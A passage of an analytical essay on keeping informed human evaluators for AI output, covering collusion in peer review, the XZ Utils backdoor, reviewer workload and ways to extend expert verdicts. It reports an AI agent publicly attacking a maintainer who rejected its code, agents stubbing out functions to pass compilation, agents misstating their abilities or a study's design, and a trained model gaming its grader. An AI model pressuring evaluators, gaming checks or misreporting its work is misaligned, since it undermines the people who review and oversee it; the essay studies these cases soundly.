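Three people can get around a ban on reciprocal pairs if each reviews the next one's paper. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies assignments that rule out longer loops as well. Xing and Brian point out that this gets harder as the forbidden loops get longer, and a ring with one more member can still evade the ban.

A cap on each pair doesn't stop a ring with many members. If four allies each have a 50% chance of getting a paper and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one gets it is 94%. Li and colleagues calculate that a conference can grant an ally's bid at most 2.6% of the time if it wants to keep this chance below 10% for a ring of five. Xing and Brian emphasise that randomisation also makes it harder for colluders to punish cheats and keep the deal going, because they can't tell whether a partner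 who failed to get their paper broke the agreement or was just unlucky.

The cap Q can't be low when few people know the material. If a piece of work needs v verdicts and N people know the material, Q must be at least v/N. For a novel with three available readers and two verdicts per summary, Q must be at least two thirds. With such material, choosing evaluators at random from the few who know it protects the developer much less than an occasional outside check does.

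Conferences also rely on punishment (P in the earlier formula), which deters only people who think they might be caught. NeurIPS (2026) threatens to reject all of a colluder's papers and says it may inform their employer and other conferences. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, ICML may reject every paper by any author of an offending paper, even if that author knew nothing about the collusion. This rule gives senior researchers a reason to watch their coauthors, but it also makes a false accusation more harmful.

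### Editors who choose the reviewers

None of this helps if the person who assigns the evaluators is part of the ring. At many journals, an editor chooses the reviewers and then decides whether to publish the paper. A 2025 study in the journal PNAS, by Reese Richardson and colleagues, examined organised fraud in scientific publishing, including by *paper mills*, businesses that sell fake or poor research papers. The researchers looked for editors at the journal PLOS ONE who had accepted unusually many papers that were later retracted or publicly criticised. The 45 editors they flagged had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30% of its retractions. Papers handled by these editors were about 33 times as likely to be retracted as the rest.

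More than half of the flagged editors had also written papers that PLOS ONE later retracted. This is strong evidence that the problem is concentrated, but it doesn't prove that each editor colluded. A careless editor could attract paper mills without colluding with them. Publishers also tend to examine an editor's other papers after finding a bad one, which would make retractions more concentrated.

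A developer could have the same weakness if one employee or contractor recruits the evaluators, assigns the work and settles disputes. Splitting these jobs among different people would help, and so would comparing each recruiter's approved work with later failures, as Richardson's team did with retractions.

### Infiltration and pressure

Collusion corrupts someone who is already an evaluator. In *infiltration*, someone becomes an evaluator in order to misuse the position. *Pressure* is an attempt to force an honest evaluator to change a verdict. They call for different safeguards:

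| Threat | Who acts dishonestly | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The evaluator and the party being judged | Random assignment, outside checks, penalties |
| Infiltration | A newcomer who gains the evaluator's position | Identity checks, approval by a second person, limits on what one person can release |
| Pressure | The party being judged, or its supporters | Hidden names, shared decisions, freezing scores, bans |

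The best-known recent case of infiltration in software concerns XZ Utils, a free data-compression program included in most Linux systems. For years one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. The next year, other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and eventually published new versions of the program.

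In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door. On some systems, it would have let the attacker run commands through the software administrators use to log in remotely. Part of the harmful code was disguised as test data, and the step that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the back door in March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few machines in ordinary use.

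Jia Tan had prior context from more than two years of work on the project, so a test of knowledge would not have kept the attacker out. Random assignment would have done little with only two maintainers. The threat of punishment was also weak, because someone using a false name has almost nothing to lose. With no reward for the insider, the earlier condition is p ≥ G/(G + P). As the penalty P approaches zero, p approaches 1, so outsiders would have to check everything the person approves. Projects can at least do this for the most dangerous steps, by requiring a second person to approve each release and by checking automatically that the package matches the public source code.

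Infiltrators have also appeared in peer review, where some authors have invented reviewers to get a favourable assignment (Jecmen et al., 2020). If a developer advertises well-paid work for people who know a certain program, some people might learn it just to get the job. Checking that candidates were active in the project before the advertisement would exclude most of them, but not someone as patient as Jia Tan.

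An AI can also pressure the people who evaluate it. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and blamed his decision on prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology. The project did not accept the change.

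This is a single case, and the attack failed. But an agent can write such a post with almost no effort, and the maintainer then has to deal with the damage to their reputation. A less established maintainer might approve the next change to avoid trouble, and the agent would get a favourable verdict without the maintainer having agreed to anything.

In November 2025, somebody used a flaw in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for peer review, to collect and release the names of authors and reviewers for many papers. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment began to arrive immediately, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores (ICLR, 2026). Within about two days of learning of the flaw, the organisers had restored the earlier reviews and assigned new area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee papers (ICLR, 2025). ICLR later banned community members who had taken part,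 and rejected their papers.

Restoring the old scores removed much of the reason to threaten reviewers, because a changed score no longer counted. It also discarded changes that reviewers had made for good reasons, such as an author's convincing reply. A developer could similarly record each verdict before the party being judged learns who gave it.

Hiding evaluators' names protects them from pressure but does little against collusion, since colluders can tell each other who they are. It can also make collusion harder to catch, because outsiders can't see that a reviewer and an author are old friends. Conferences deal with this by hiding reviewers' names from authors while letting the organisers know who both are. Open-source maintainers usually decide in public under their own names, which lets everyone see who approved a change but leaves the maintainers exposed to pressure. A project could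 announce rejections in the name of the whole team and keep a private record of who made each decision.

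## Keeping enough people who know the material

Random assignment and outside checks protect a developer better when more people know the material. That number changes as people leave a project and others learn it, mostly by working on it. Those who know the material can check a limited amount of work, and AI agents have made it easy to send them more.

Suppose that r people a year come to know some part of a program, and that each person who knows it has a chance d of leaving within the year. The number of people who know it settles at

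r / d,

where arrivals balance departures. With one newcomer a year and a 20% chance of leaving, that is five people. If only one newcomer arrives every two years, the number eventually falls to 2.5, but after the first year it is still 4.5. A project can therefore neglect its newcomers for some time before anyone notices a shortage.

### More work for the same reviewers

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the demand for review has grown, using 1.2 million pull requests in 294 popular open-source projects. It fits a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, projects it through 2025, and compares the projection with what happened. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week. The share that maintainers merged was 1% below the projection.

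The change was much larger for one-time contributors, who had submitted only one pull request or issue to a project. The share of their pull requests that maintainers merged was 18% below the projection, a fall from about 50% to 41%. They submitted about 6% more pull requests, so the number merged fell by less, roughly 13%.

One-time contributors sent about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and people who had contributed more than once sent the rest, though maintainers often complain about strangers who send AI-written code and disappear. A few busy projects may account for much of the increase. Kibana, a program for exploring data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

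Afroz and colleagues couldn't see who had used AI, so other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's growth, may explain part of the result. The data also end in December 2025, so someone who first contributed that autumn and came back in the new year counts as a one-time contributor. This may exaggerate the rise in one-time contributors.

AI-written code may also take longer to discuss. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Conversations started by a human reviewer had 11.8% more comments when the code was written by an AI agent than when it was written by a person. The difference is small, an average of 1.97 comments compared with 1.76, and the figure for agents' code is based on only 6,519 conversations.

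The count also includes the agents' replies. Agents replied in about two thirds of these conversations, so people wrote at most 1.3 of the 1.97 comments on average. People therefore wrote fewer comments per conversation about AI code, although the reviewer still had to read the agent's replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the reviewer found out only later that the agent couldn't create one.

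Reviewers say their workload has grown. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. One objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The percentages may not hold for developers in general, because the researchers recruited partly from projects known to receive AI-written code, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

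Many AI-written changes take up no reviewer's time because no person reviews them. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of AI agents' pull requests in a large collection from popular projects had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. Maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment.

### What makes a change reviewable

How long a review takes depends partly on what the submitter provides. Rahman and colleagues call a pull request *reviewable* if it is worth a reviewer's time because it has enough explanation, evidence and focus, and a person who will take responsibility for it. A correct change with no explanation of why the project needs it can be harder to review than an unfinished one whose author says what is missing.

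Before AI, someone usually had to learn a little about a project to write a plausible change to it, so the change was some evidence that they knew the project. An AI agent can write the code, the tests and a fluent description for a person who understands none of them. The reviewer then has to work out the change's purpose and risks alone. Rahman and colleagues call the work left to the reviewer "reviewability debt".

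They asked respondents how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming that the automated tests had passed. The table shows the share who were likely or very likely to accept:

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
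| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is largest for reorganised code. Tests may not reveal that reorganising the code has changed what the program does, so the reviewer relies heavily on the author having understood the old code. But the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

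The most common reason respondents put off reviewing an AI-written pull request was a vague or generic description (65%). About half put it off when the pull request was very large or lacked tests for new behaviour. When judging a newcomer's AI-written change, 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback and 81% to evidence of testing, but only 23% to an active GitHub profile. A profile is weak evidence that the person understands this particular change, and AI has made impressive profiles easier to build.

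### How projects ration attention

Some projects have turned these expectations into rules. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found policies on AI contributions in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted work, 51% required contributors to disclose it, and 74% required a person to be involved. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell people not to contribute code they can't explain without AI's help. The maintainers of Immich, a photo program, ask people not to submit AI-generated pull requests at all, because they have found that these need too much back-and-forth.

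A larger study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), covered 281 policies, including 245 from the 2,000 most popular projects. Of these policies, 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code and 15% forbade it. The makeup of the sample had also changed, so the rise from 78% doesn't show that projects have become more welcoming. The policies contained 188 measures against low-quality AI work, of which 48% were closing pull requests, 21% banning users, and 14% excluding fully autonomous agents. Some projects limit how many pull requests a person can submit, or restrict newcomers. The study didn't measure how often maintainers enforce these written rules.

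Turning work away can save a lot of time. The cURL project, which makes a data-transfer program, used to pay people for reporting security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, and the project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. If every report takes an hour to check, finding a valid one now takes at least 20 hours instead of about 6.

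Suppose a project instead gives each report a three-minute screening that lets through 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 reports, five of them valid, the screening takes 5 hours and passes 4 valid reports and 19 others. Checking those takes another 23 hours, so the project spends 7 hours per valid report instead of 20. But it has also turned away one in five useful contributors, who might have become a maintainer.

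Afroz and colleagues worry about this loss. They surveyed 229 practitioners about which remedies they were likely to adopt. Stricter automated checks were the most popular (73%), followed by closing submissions that show obvious warning signs without reading them (71%). Only 34% were likely to rotate the job of sorting submissions or invite the wider community to help. That remedy would give more people practice at reviewing, but it would take time from people who have little to spare.

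Asking newcomers to show that they understand their change does less damage to recruitment. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents would ask this of a newcomer suspected of sending careless AI work, while 13% would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output. Respondents may be less patient in practice, when they have a full queue. AI can also write the explanation, so this test will work only as long as reviewers can use follow-up questions to identify people who don't understand the code.

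### Sending reviews to people who need to learn

A project also has to replace the people who leave. Every review gives someone a chance to learn the code, but reviews usually go to people who already know it. Programs that recommend reviewers often reinforce this by choosing whoever has written or reviewed most of the affected files. This helps the current change but concentrates knowledge in a few people.

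Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, designed a code reviewer recommender that also considers who might leave the project. They count someone as knowing a file if that person has changed or reviewed it. A file is *abandoned* if nobody on the project knows it and *hoarded* if only one person does. *Files at risk* are known by so few people that the project could lose all knowledge of them, or already has.

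If two or fewer people know any file in a change, the recommender looks for someone who would learn from the review and is likely to stay. It gives each candidate a score of

The formula multiplies the share of the files a person doesn't know by the fraction of the past year's months in which they were active, and by their share of the project's commits and reviews in that year.

A *commit* is a recorded change to the code. Candidates must already know at least one of the files. Suppose a change affects four files:

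| Candidate | Files known | Months active | Share of recent work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 4 of 4 | 12 | 20% | 0 |
| Sam | 3 of 4 | 12 | 8% | 0.020 |
| Omar | 1 of 4 | 12 | 4% | 0.030 |
| Priya | 1 of 4 | 3 | 4% | 0.0075 |

The recommender picks Omar. Mei is the best expert but has nothing new to learn, and Priya would learn as much as Omar but seems less likely to stay.

If at least three people know every file, the recommender looks for an expert instead. It uses a method from Microsoft called WhoDo, which scores people by how much they have recently worked on the files and nearby code, then divides the score by

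e^(0.5 × number of open reviews).

Someone with four open reviews has their score divided by about 7.4, so a less experienced colleague with none may get the job.

Switching at about three people makes sense because each additional person adds less protection. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing everyone who knows a file is 20% with one person, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Training the second person reduces the risk by 16 percentage points, and training the third reduces it by about 3. But people don't always leave independently, and a company that closes a team may lose all three at once.

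Hajari and colleagues tested the recommender by simulating more than 80,000 past reviews from five large projects. For each review, they replaced one randomly chosen reviewer with the recommender's choice and credited the new reviewer with knowing the files from then on. Compared with what actually happened, the average expertise of reviewers rose by 3%, the concentration of reviews among a few people fell by 12%, and the number of files at risk fell by 28%.

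Simpler approaches did worse. Choosing reviewers by who had written or reviewed the files left more files at risk. WhoDo alone spread the work but gave too much to people with little commitment to the project, which also put more files at risk. Always favouring learners who seemed likely to stay on the project reduced the risk but lowered reviewers' expertise too much. The combined method sends work to learners only where knowledge is scarce, so it can use experts elsewhere.

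The simulation counts a file as known after one review. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments approached their usual level of usefulness only after about three reviews of the same code, so the 28% may overstate how much usable knowledge the method would spread. A simulation also can't show whether learners would miss more faults, or whether experts would mind reviewing less of the code they know best. A project could reduce the risk of missed faults by pairing each learner with an expert on important changes, though this would take a second person's time.

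### What people learn when AI writes the code

When a person writes a code change and a colleague reviews it, both get to know the code a little better. If an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who does, and if no person reviews it, perhaps nobody learns anything. The person who directed the agent may still learn a lot by planning the change and reading the result, or almost nothing by approving it unread.

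People can learn a program without writing all of it. Earlier research that Hajari and colleagues cite found that reviewing code increased the number of files developers saw by 100% to 150%. People could keep up much of their knowledge by reviewing agents' work as closely as they review each other's.

Human reviewers seem to review agents' code differently from code written by people. Zhong and colleagues sorted the opening comments of review conversations by purpose. When a person had written the code, 31% of human reviewers' comments were questions to help them understand it, such as why the author had removed something. When an agent had written the code, 17% were. Comments in which reviewers explained something or pointed to a useful example made up 4% to 6% in both cases.

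Reviewers who ask fewer questions may be learning less about why the code is as it is. But agents may also get simpler tasks, which need fewer questions, and reviewers may see little point in asking an agent about its intentions. The figures don't show how much anyone remembered.

Experienced people also teach less when they don't see a person trying to learn. Rahman and colleagues got usable answers about effort from 128 respondents, and 57% said they put more into a review when the contributor had visibly worked on the change. 45% described doing something closer to an audit when the code seemed to come straight from a prompt. Several had stopped writing long explanations for contributors who seemed to be pasting in AI output.

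Mentors in open-source projects described a similar problem on a mailing list that Afroz and colleagues studied. A beginner's mistakes used to show what the beginner had misunderstood, so the mentor knew what to explain. AI-written code hides those misunderstandings. A beginner who uses AI to polish a change may get it merged sooner and learn less from the review.

In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite an industry survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from AI and the most trouble reviewing its code. Wang and colleagues also found that agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems were consistently longer than the original human solutions, so reviewers have more to read.

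AI could also help people learn. An agent can explain an unfamiliar file at any hour, without using up a maintainer's patience. To find out whether the help outweighs the loss, a project could randomly assign newcomers to write changes by hand, direct an agent, or review an agent's changes. A month later, each newcomer would work without AI to find faults planted in the same part of the program. Measuring only how quickly the newcomers finished their original tasks would not show whether they could judge the next change.

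### What old knowledge was worth in the Bun rewrite

Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun from Zig into Rust shows how a team can keep its knowledge of its code through a change too large for anyone to read in full. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. AI agents did it in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used, so this is an insider's account.

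Sumner's knowledge mattered most before the agents wrote any code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory, because mistakes about this had caused many of Bun's crashes. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

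One agent translated each file, and two others looked for faults in the result. When Sumner saw a recurring problem in the output, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. For instance, when the agents were told to make the program compile, they began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Each change to the instructions could improve thousands of lines.

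Bun's team could reuse its existing tests on the Rust translation because they were written in TypeScript, not Zig. The tests recorded years of knowledge about how the program should behave, so nobody had to remember it all. Before merging the translation, Sumner made sure that the tests were actually running and that the agents hadn't skipped any. He also compared much of the Rust with the original Zig and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between them.

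Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust, which closely copies it. This seems mostly plausible, but the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One fault involved a line that checked a condition and also added a file to a list. In Zig, the whole line ran in every version of the program. The matching Rust command runs only in test versions, so the released version never added the file to the list, and a feature for updating web pages during development sometimes broke. Someone who knew the old code well could easily have thought the new line was correct, because finding the fault took knowledge of Rust as well as of Bun.

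The 19 show where old knowledge can mislead a reviewer. They don't suggest that the translation was a mistake, since the new version also fixed 128 faults that users could reproduce in the old one. A team doing a similar translation could list the commands that look alike in both languages but behave differently, and have someone who knows the new language check every use of them.

The team plans to rewrite the code gradually in a more typical Rust style. As the old structure disappears, what its members know about Bun will slowly go out of date unless they do much of this work themselves or read the agents' changes closely, rather than relying on the tests.

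## Extending a few informed verdicts to much AI output

People who know the material can judge only a small share of what AI produces. A developer has to extend those verdicts to the rest in order to train or measure a model on it.

### A thousand expensive verdicts

One option for training, proposed by a commenter replying to Wei Dai, is to do a lot of RLHF on short inputs and then use about 1,000 very expensive verdicts on long ones. A budget of $2 million would allow $2,000 per verdict, or perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Alternatively, 100 skilled employees could each spend five days per verdict and finish all 1,000 in 50 days. Five days is enough to learn the material in the earlier 40-hour example, so even evaluators new to it would suffice.

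The commenter also suggested a way to combine these verdicts with cheap ones. One part of the reward model learns to predict hundreds of thousands of cheap labels, and another part learns how far the expert labels differ from them. The score of an output x is then

r(x) = w(x) + d(x),

where w(x) is the predicted cheap label and d(x) the predicted gap. Suppose people who haven't read a novel give a fluent summary 8 out of 10, while readers give it 5 because it leaves out the ending. The first part learns the 8, and the second should learn to take off 3. If the gap follows a simple pattern, such as outsiders overrating fluent summaries, 1,000 examples could be plenty. If it depends on the details of each book, they may teach the model little about the next one.

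The closest tests use somewhat different designs. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model on cheap labels from a smaller model and then on correct ones. They priced correct labels at $1 and cheap ones at 10 cents, and looked for the best way to split a fixed budget between them on two-choice questions. Buying only cheap labels worked best up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and only correct labels were worth buying from $1,024. A developer with 1,000 expert verdicts would be close to the point where cheap labels stopped helping. More capable models also seemed to need fewer labels, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on one test after ten examples. But these models already had most of the knowledge they needed and mainly had to learn what the task was.

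Ye and Benton came closer to the proposal. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments, with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, standing in for the human expert. A second copy of Haiku graded the plans during training. At intervals the expert graded a fresh batch, and the researchers trained the grader to reproduce the expert's reasoning and scores. This worked as well as training directly on the expert's scores and used a tenth as many expert verdicts. The method still needed 3,000 verdicts at the start and 1,500 more at each update. At $2,000 per verdict, the first batch alone would cost $6 million.

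In a parallel experiment on short stories, Ye and Benton tried a grader that learned only from the expert's scores, as the second part of the proposed reward model would. Within 200 training steps of each update, the story-writing model's scores from the grader were rising while the expert's opinion of its stories fell. Graders that learned from the expert's written comments did much better, even without the scores. Informed verdicts should therefore come with reasons, like those the *FABLES* readers gave. The experiments may overstate how well the method works, because the expert was an AI, and its judgement may be easier for another AI to imitate than a maintainer's. The plans and stories were also only about 1,000 words long, so the expert didn't have to read a book before judging them.

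*MemReward* (2026) reports that small models trained with true rewards for 20% of the examples and predicted rewards for the rest performed nearly as well as models trained with true rewards for all of them. The predictions may have contributed little to this result. When the researchers flipped each prediction with a 50% chance, which made the predictions random, one model's average score fell by only about a point.

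### Correcting an AI grader's average

Measuring a model can take far fewer verdicts than training one, because the developer needs only an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to combine many AI judgements with a few human ones. Let f be the AI grader's verdict on an output and Y the informed evaluator's. The grader judges all N outputs, and people also judge n others, chosen at random from the same source, which the grader judges too. The estimate is

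average of f over the N outputs + average of (Y − f) over the n audited outputs.

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of all outputs. Of 200 audited outputs, it accepts 82% and people accept 58%. The corrected acceptance rate is 80% + (58% − 82%) = 56%.

Nearly all of that correction comes from the people's verdicts, which alone would have given 58%. The grader accounts for the last two percentage points because it accepted slightly more of the audited outputs than of the whole collection, which suggests that the audited outputs were slightly better than average.

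The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N,

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times its square root. With people's verdicts alone, the variance is Var(Y)/n. When N is large, the grader therefore helps if its differences from people vary less than people's verdicts do. A grader that was always exactly 24 points too generous would be perfectly useful. One that is 24 points too generous on average may not be.

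The table assumes that people audit 200 outputs and accept 58% of them, and that the grader judges 10,000 outputs. An estimate from people's verdicts alone would have a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points.

| How the grader differs from people | Margin, basic method | Margin, tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 24% that people reject, never the reverse | 6.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Accepts 30% that people reject, rejects 6% that they accept | 7.7 points | 6.7 points |
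| Disagrees on 12%, equally in both directions | 4.9 points | 4.6 points |

The first two graders both accept 82% of the audited outputs, but using the second makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight λ wherever they appear. With a λ of 0, the grader has no effect, and a λ of 1 gives the basic method. The best value here is about 0.7 for the first grader and 0.3 for the second. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased.

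The third row is roughly what a decent grader can do on easier material. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best of several AI judges disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences in summaries of documents much shorter than a book.

Even a mediocre grader can pay for itself when human verdicts are expensive. To reduce the margin to 3 points, a developer would need about 1,040 human verdicts without a grader, or 840 with the first grader and the basic method. At $2,000 per verdict, the difference is $400,000. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such an audit, and warns that people who treat AI labels as correct will collect too few human labels.

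The audited outputs must be a random sample because the formula assumes that the grader makes the same errors, on average, on everything else. Developers may have informed evaluators only for popular books and active projects, which the grader may also judge more accurately. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of all outputs. Such material makes up 60% of them, and the grader overrates it by 24 points but overrates the rest by 40. The true acceptance rate is 80 − (0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 40), or about 50%, while the formula subtracts 24 points from the whole set and gives 56%. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the two sets of outputs differ, but the developer has to know how they differ.

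The audit also has to be independent of the grader's training. A grader tuned on the 200 audited outputs would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use scarce labels for both training and auditing, without setting some aside only for training. A developer could split the 200 verdicts into five groups of 40, train a grader on four groups, measure its errors on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once.

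The method doesn't correct people's mistaken verdicts. If maintainers reject good code because they dislike its style, the corrected average will include that bias. The method also corrects only the average, so it doesn't show the developer which outputs the grader overrated. Subtracting 24 points from every score wouldn't change which of two answers a reward model prefers, so training needs a correction that varies from one output to the next, such as d(x).

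### Whether an AI can read the material instead

An AI grader that had read the whole book or program might make informed people unnecessary. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can displace human reviewers, partly on the basis of rising SWE-bench scores. But writing code that passes tests is different from judging code, and maintainers in the 2026 trial would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. A more informative test is whether AI graders find the faults that informed people find.

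In 2024 they often didn't. *FABLES* tested automatic graders on 723 claims about seven of its novels, of which readers had marked 69 as unfaithful. The best grader, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in view, had an F1 score of 58.2 on the unfaithful claims. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of real errors that the grader finds and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. A perfect grader scores 100. Graders that saw only the quotations readers had chosen as evidence did worse than those that saw the whole book. The best grader's mistakes included confusing one character with another.

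More recent AI graders can beat people who are new to a text. *Lost in Stories* (2026) used stories with 1,000 planted inconsistencies, such as contradictions in the timeline or in a character's behaviour. An automatic checker found 550 of them, while human experts found 171. The checker's F1 score was 67.8 and the experts' was 28.1, on the same scale as before. The checker still missed 45% of the errors. The experts had read each story in full, but only for the task. The result is therefore a good reason not to pay evaluators who are new to a story to look for contradictions, but weaker evidence about someone who already knows the story well.

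Long texts remain difficult to check. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), an AI judge reported about 40% fewer contradictions per 10,000 words in 50,000-word stories than in 20,000-word stories, and about 40% fewer again in 100,000-word stories. A story five times as long therefore produced only about 1.8 times as many reported contradictions, which the researchers attribute to the judge failing to list them all. They instead have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in a final section of fixed length. A developer could check a whole book this way, one section at a time, if it paid for the repeated reading.

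Searching the text is cheaper than reading it all but seems to work less well. In the *FABLES* tests, a grader given only the passages found by a search did significantly worse than Claude 3 Opus given the entire book. Accuracy can also fall when an answer depends on information scattered through a long text. In *Oolong* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro's score on such questions dropped from 65% with 55,000 tokens of text to 54% with 175,000. Both models are now old, and current ones may do considerably better.

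In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models identified between 15% and 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised in pull requests. Every model did worse when given more of the surrounding code. But even the fullest input was only about 2,500 tokens, far less than an agent exploring the project itself would see.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, let agents explore. They studied changes to *agent instruction files*, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. No test can show whether a rule in these files is necessary or up to date, so projects depend on reviewers to notice bad ones. Both people and AI tools had reviewed 139 pull requests that contained an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of these (78%), the AI review missed at least one substantive concern that a person raised.

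That figure doesn't count what the AI caught and people missed, so it doesn't show that people are better reviewers overall. Some of the AI tools may also never have been asked for a thorough review. Yang and colleagues therefore gave three agents the full code of each project and asked them to review the changes again. Each agent raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised, and together they raised 6.9%. They caught none of the 38 cases in which a file referred to something that had never existed in the project. Among the concerns that all three agents missed and whose outcome was known, code authors had acted on 71%, so the missed concerns weren't all trivial.

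These percentages are so low partly because the test was strict. An agent got credit only for raising the same concern as the human reviewer, not for finding other valid problems. A second person might not have raised many of the same concerns either, but the study didn't measure this. The researchers removed parts of the projects' history so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, but this may also have hidden the reasons behind a rule. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models are now available. About a third of the GPT-5.5 agent's reviews were brief dismissals that didn't engage with the file.

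One of the study's examples of an invented fact also looks doubtful. Two agents said that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, but the human reviewer had confirmed that it was Java 21. Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the agents may have applied newer knowledge to an older file.

Instruction files are unusually hard for an AI agent to review, because it may load the file and follow its rules. Yang and colleagues cite much better results on ordinary code, where individual tools found 20% to 32% of the problems on one benchmark and the best tool found over 70% on another. The study is best read as evidence that AI reviewers can miss questions about what a project needs, even when they have its code.

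An author can sometimes catch an AI's mistakes about a project without checking any data. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recounts how Claude Fable 5, while helping with the paper, presented accurate tables but made three false claims about how the study worked, including one about the purpose of a program. The author noticed that the account didn't fit the experiment's design. Checking only the numbers would not have revealed the errors, though this is a single anecdote.

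### Checklists written from the repository

Instead of asking an AI for an overall verdict, a developer can have it apply explicit criteria. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore a program's code and write a *rubric*, or checklist, for each problem. The criteria cover whether a fix changes only what it needs to, meets the request, leaves the tests intact and should run correctly. Each has a weight w from 1 ("nice to have") to 3 ("must have"). Another model then gives each criterion a score s of 1 or 0, and the fix receives

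sum of (w × s) / sum of w.

A fix that meets criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1 but fails another with a weight of 3 scores 6/9, or 0.67.

Raghavendra and colleagues had a model write 16 fixes for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and used the rubric to choose one. The chosen fix passed the benchmark's tests 54.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 65.6% for a perfect choice. The best alternative method's choice passed 50.2% of the time. When a weaker model wrote the fixes, the rubric's choice passed 40.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for a random choice.

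Some fixes that passed the tests failed the rubrics. In a sample of 100 problems, 54% of the rubrics' criticisms of these fixes were useful, mostly because the fix had missed the root cause or an unusual situation. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise misguided. GPT-5 classified the criticisms, and maintainers might have judged them differently.

Maintainers could improve the rubrics by deleting bad criteria and adding ones the agent couldn't have known to include, such as ruling out a design the project has already rejected. If a maintainer spent an hour editing a rubric that was then used for 16 fixes, that would be less than four minutes per fix, but a bad criterion would affect all 16.

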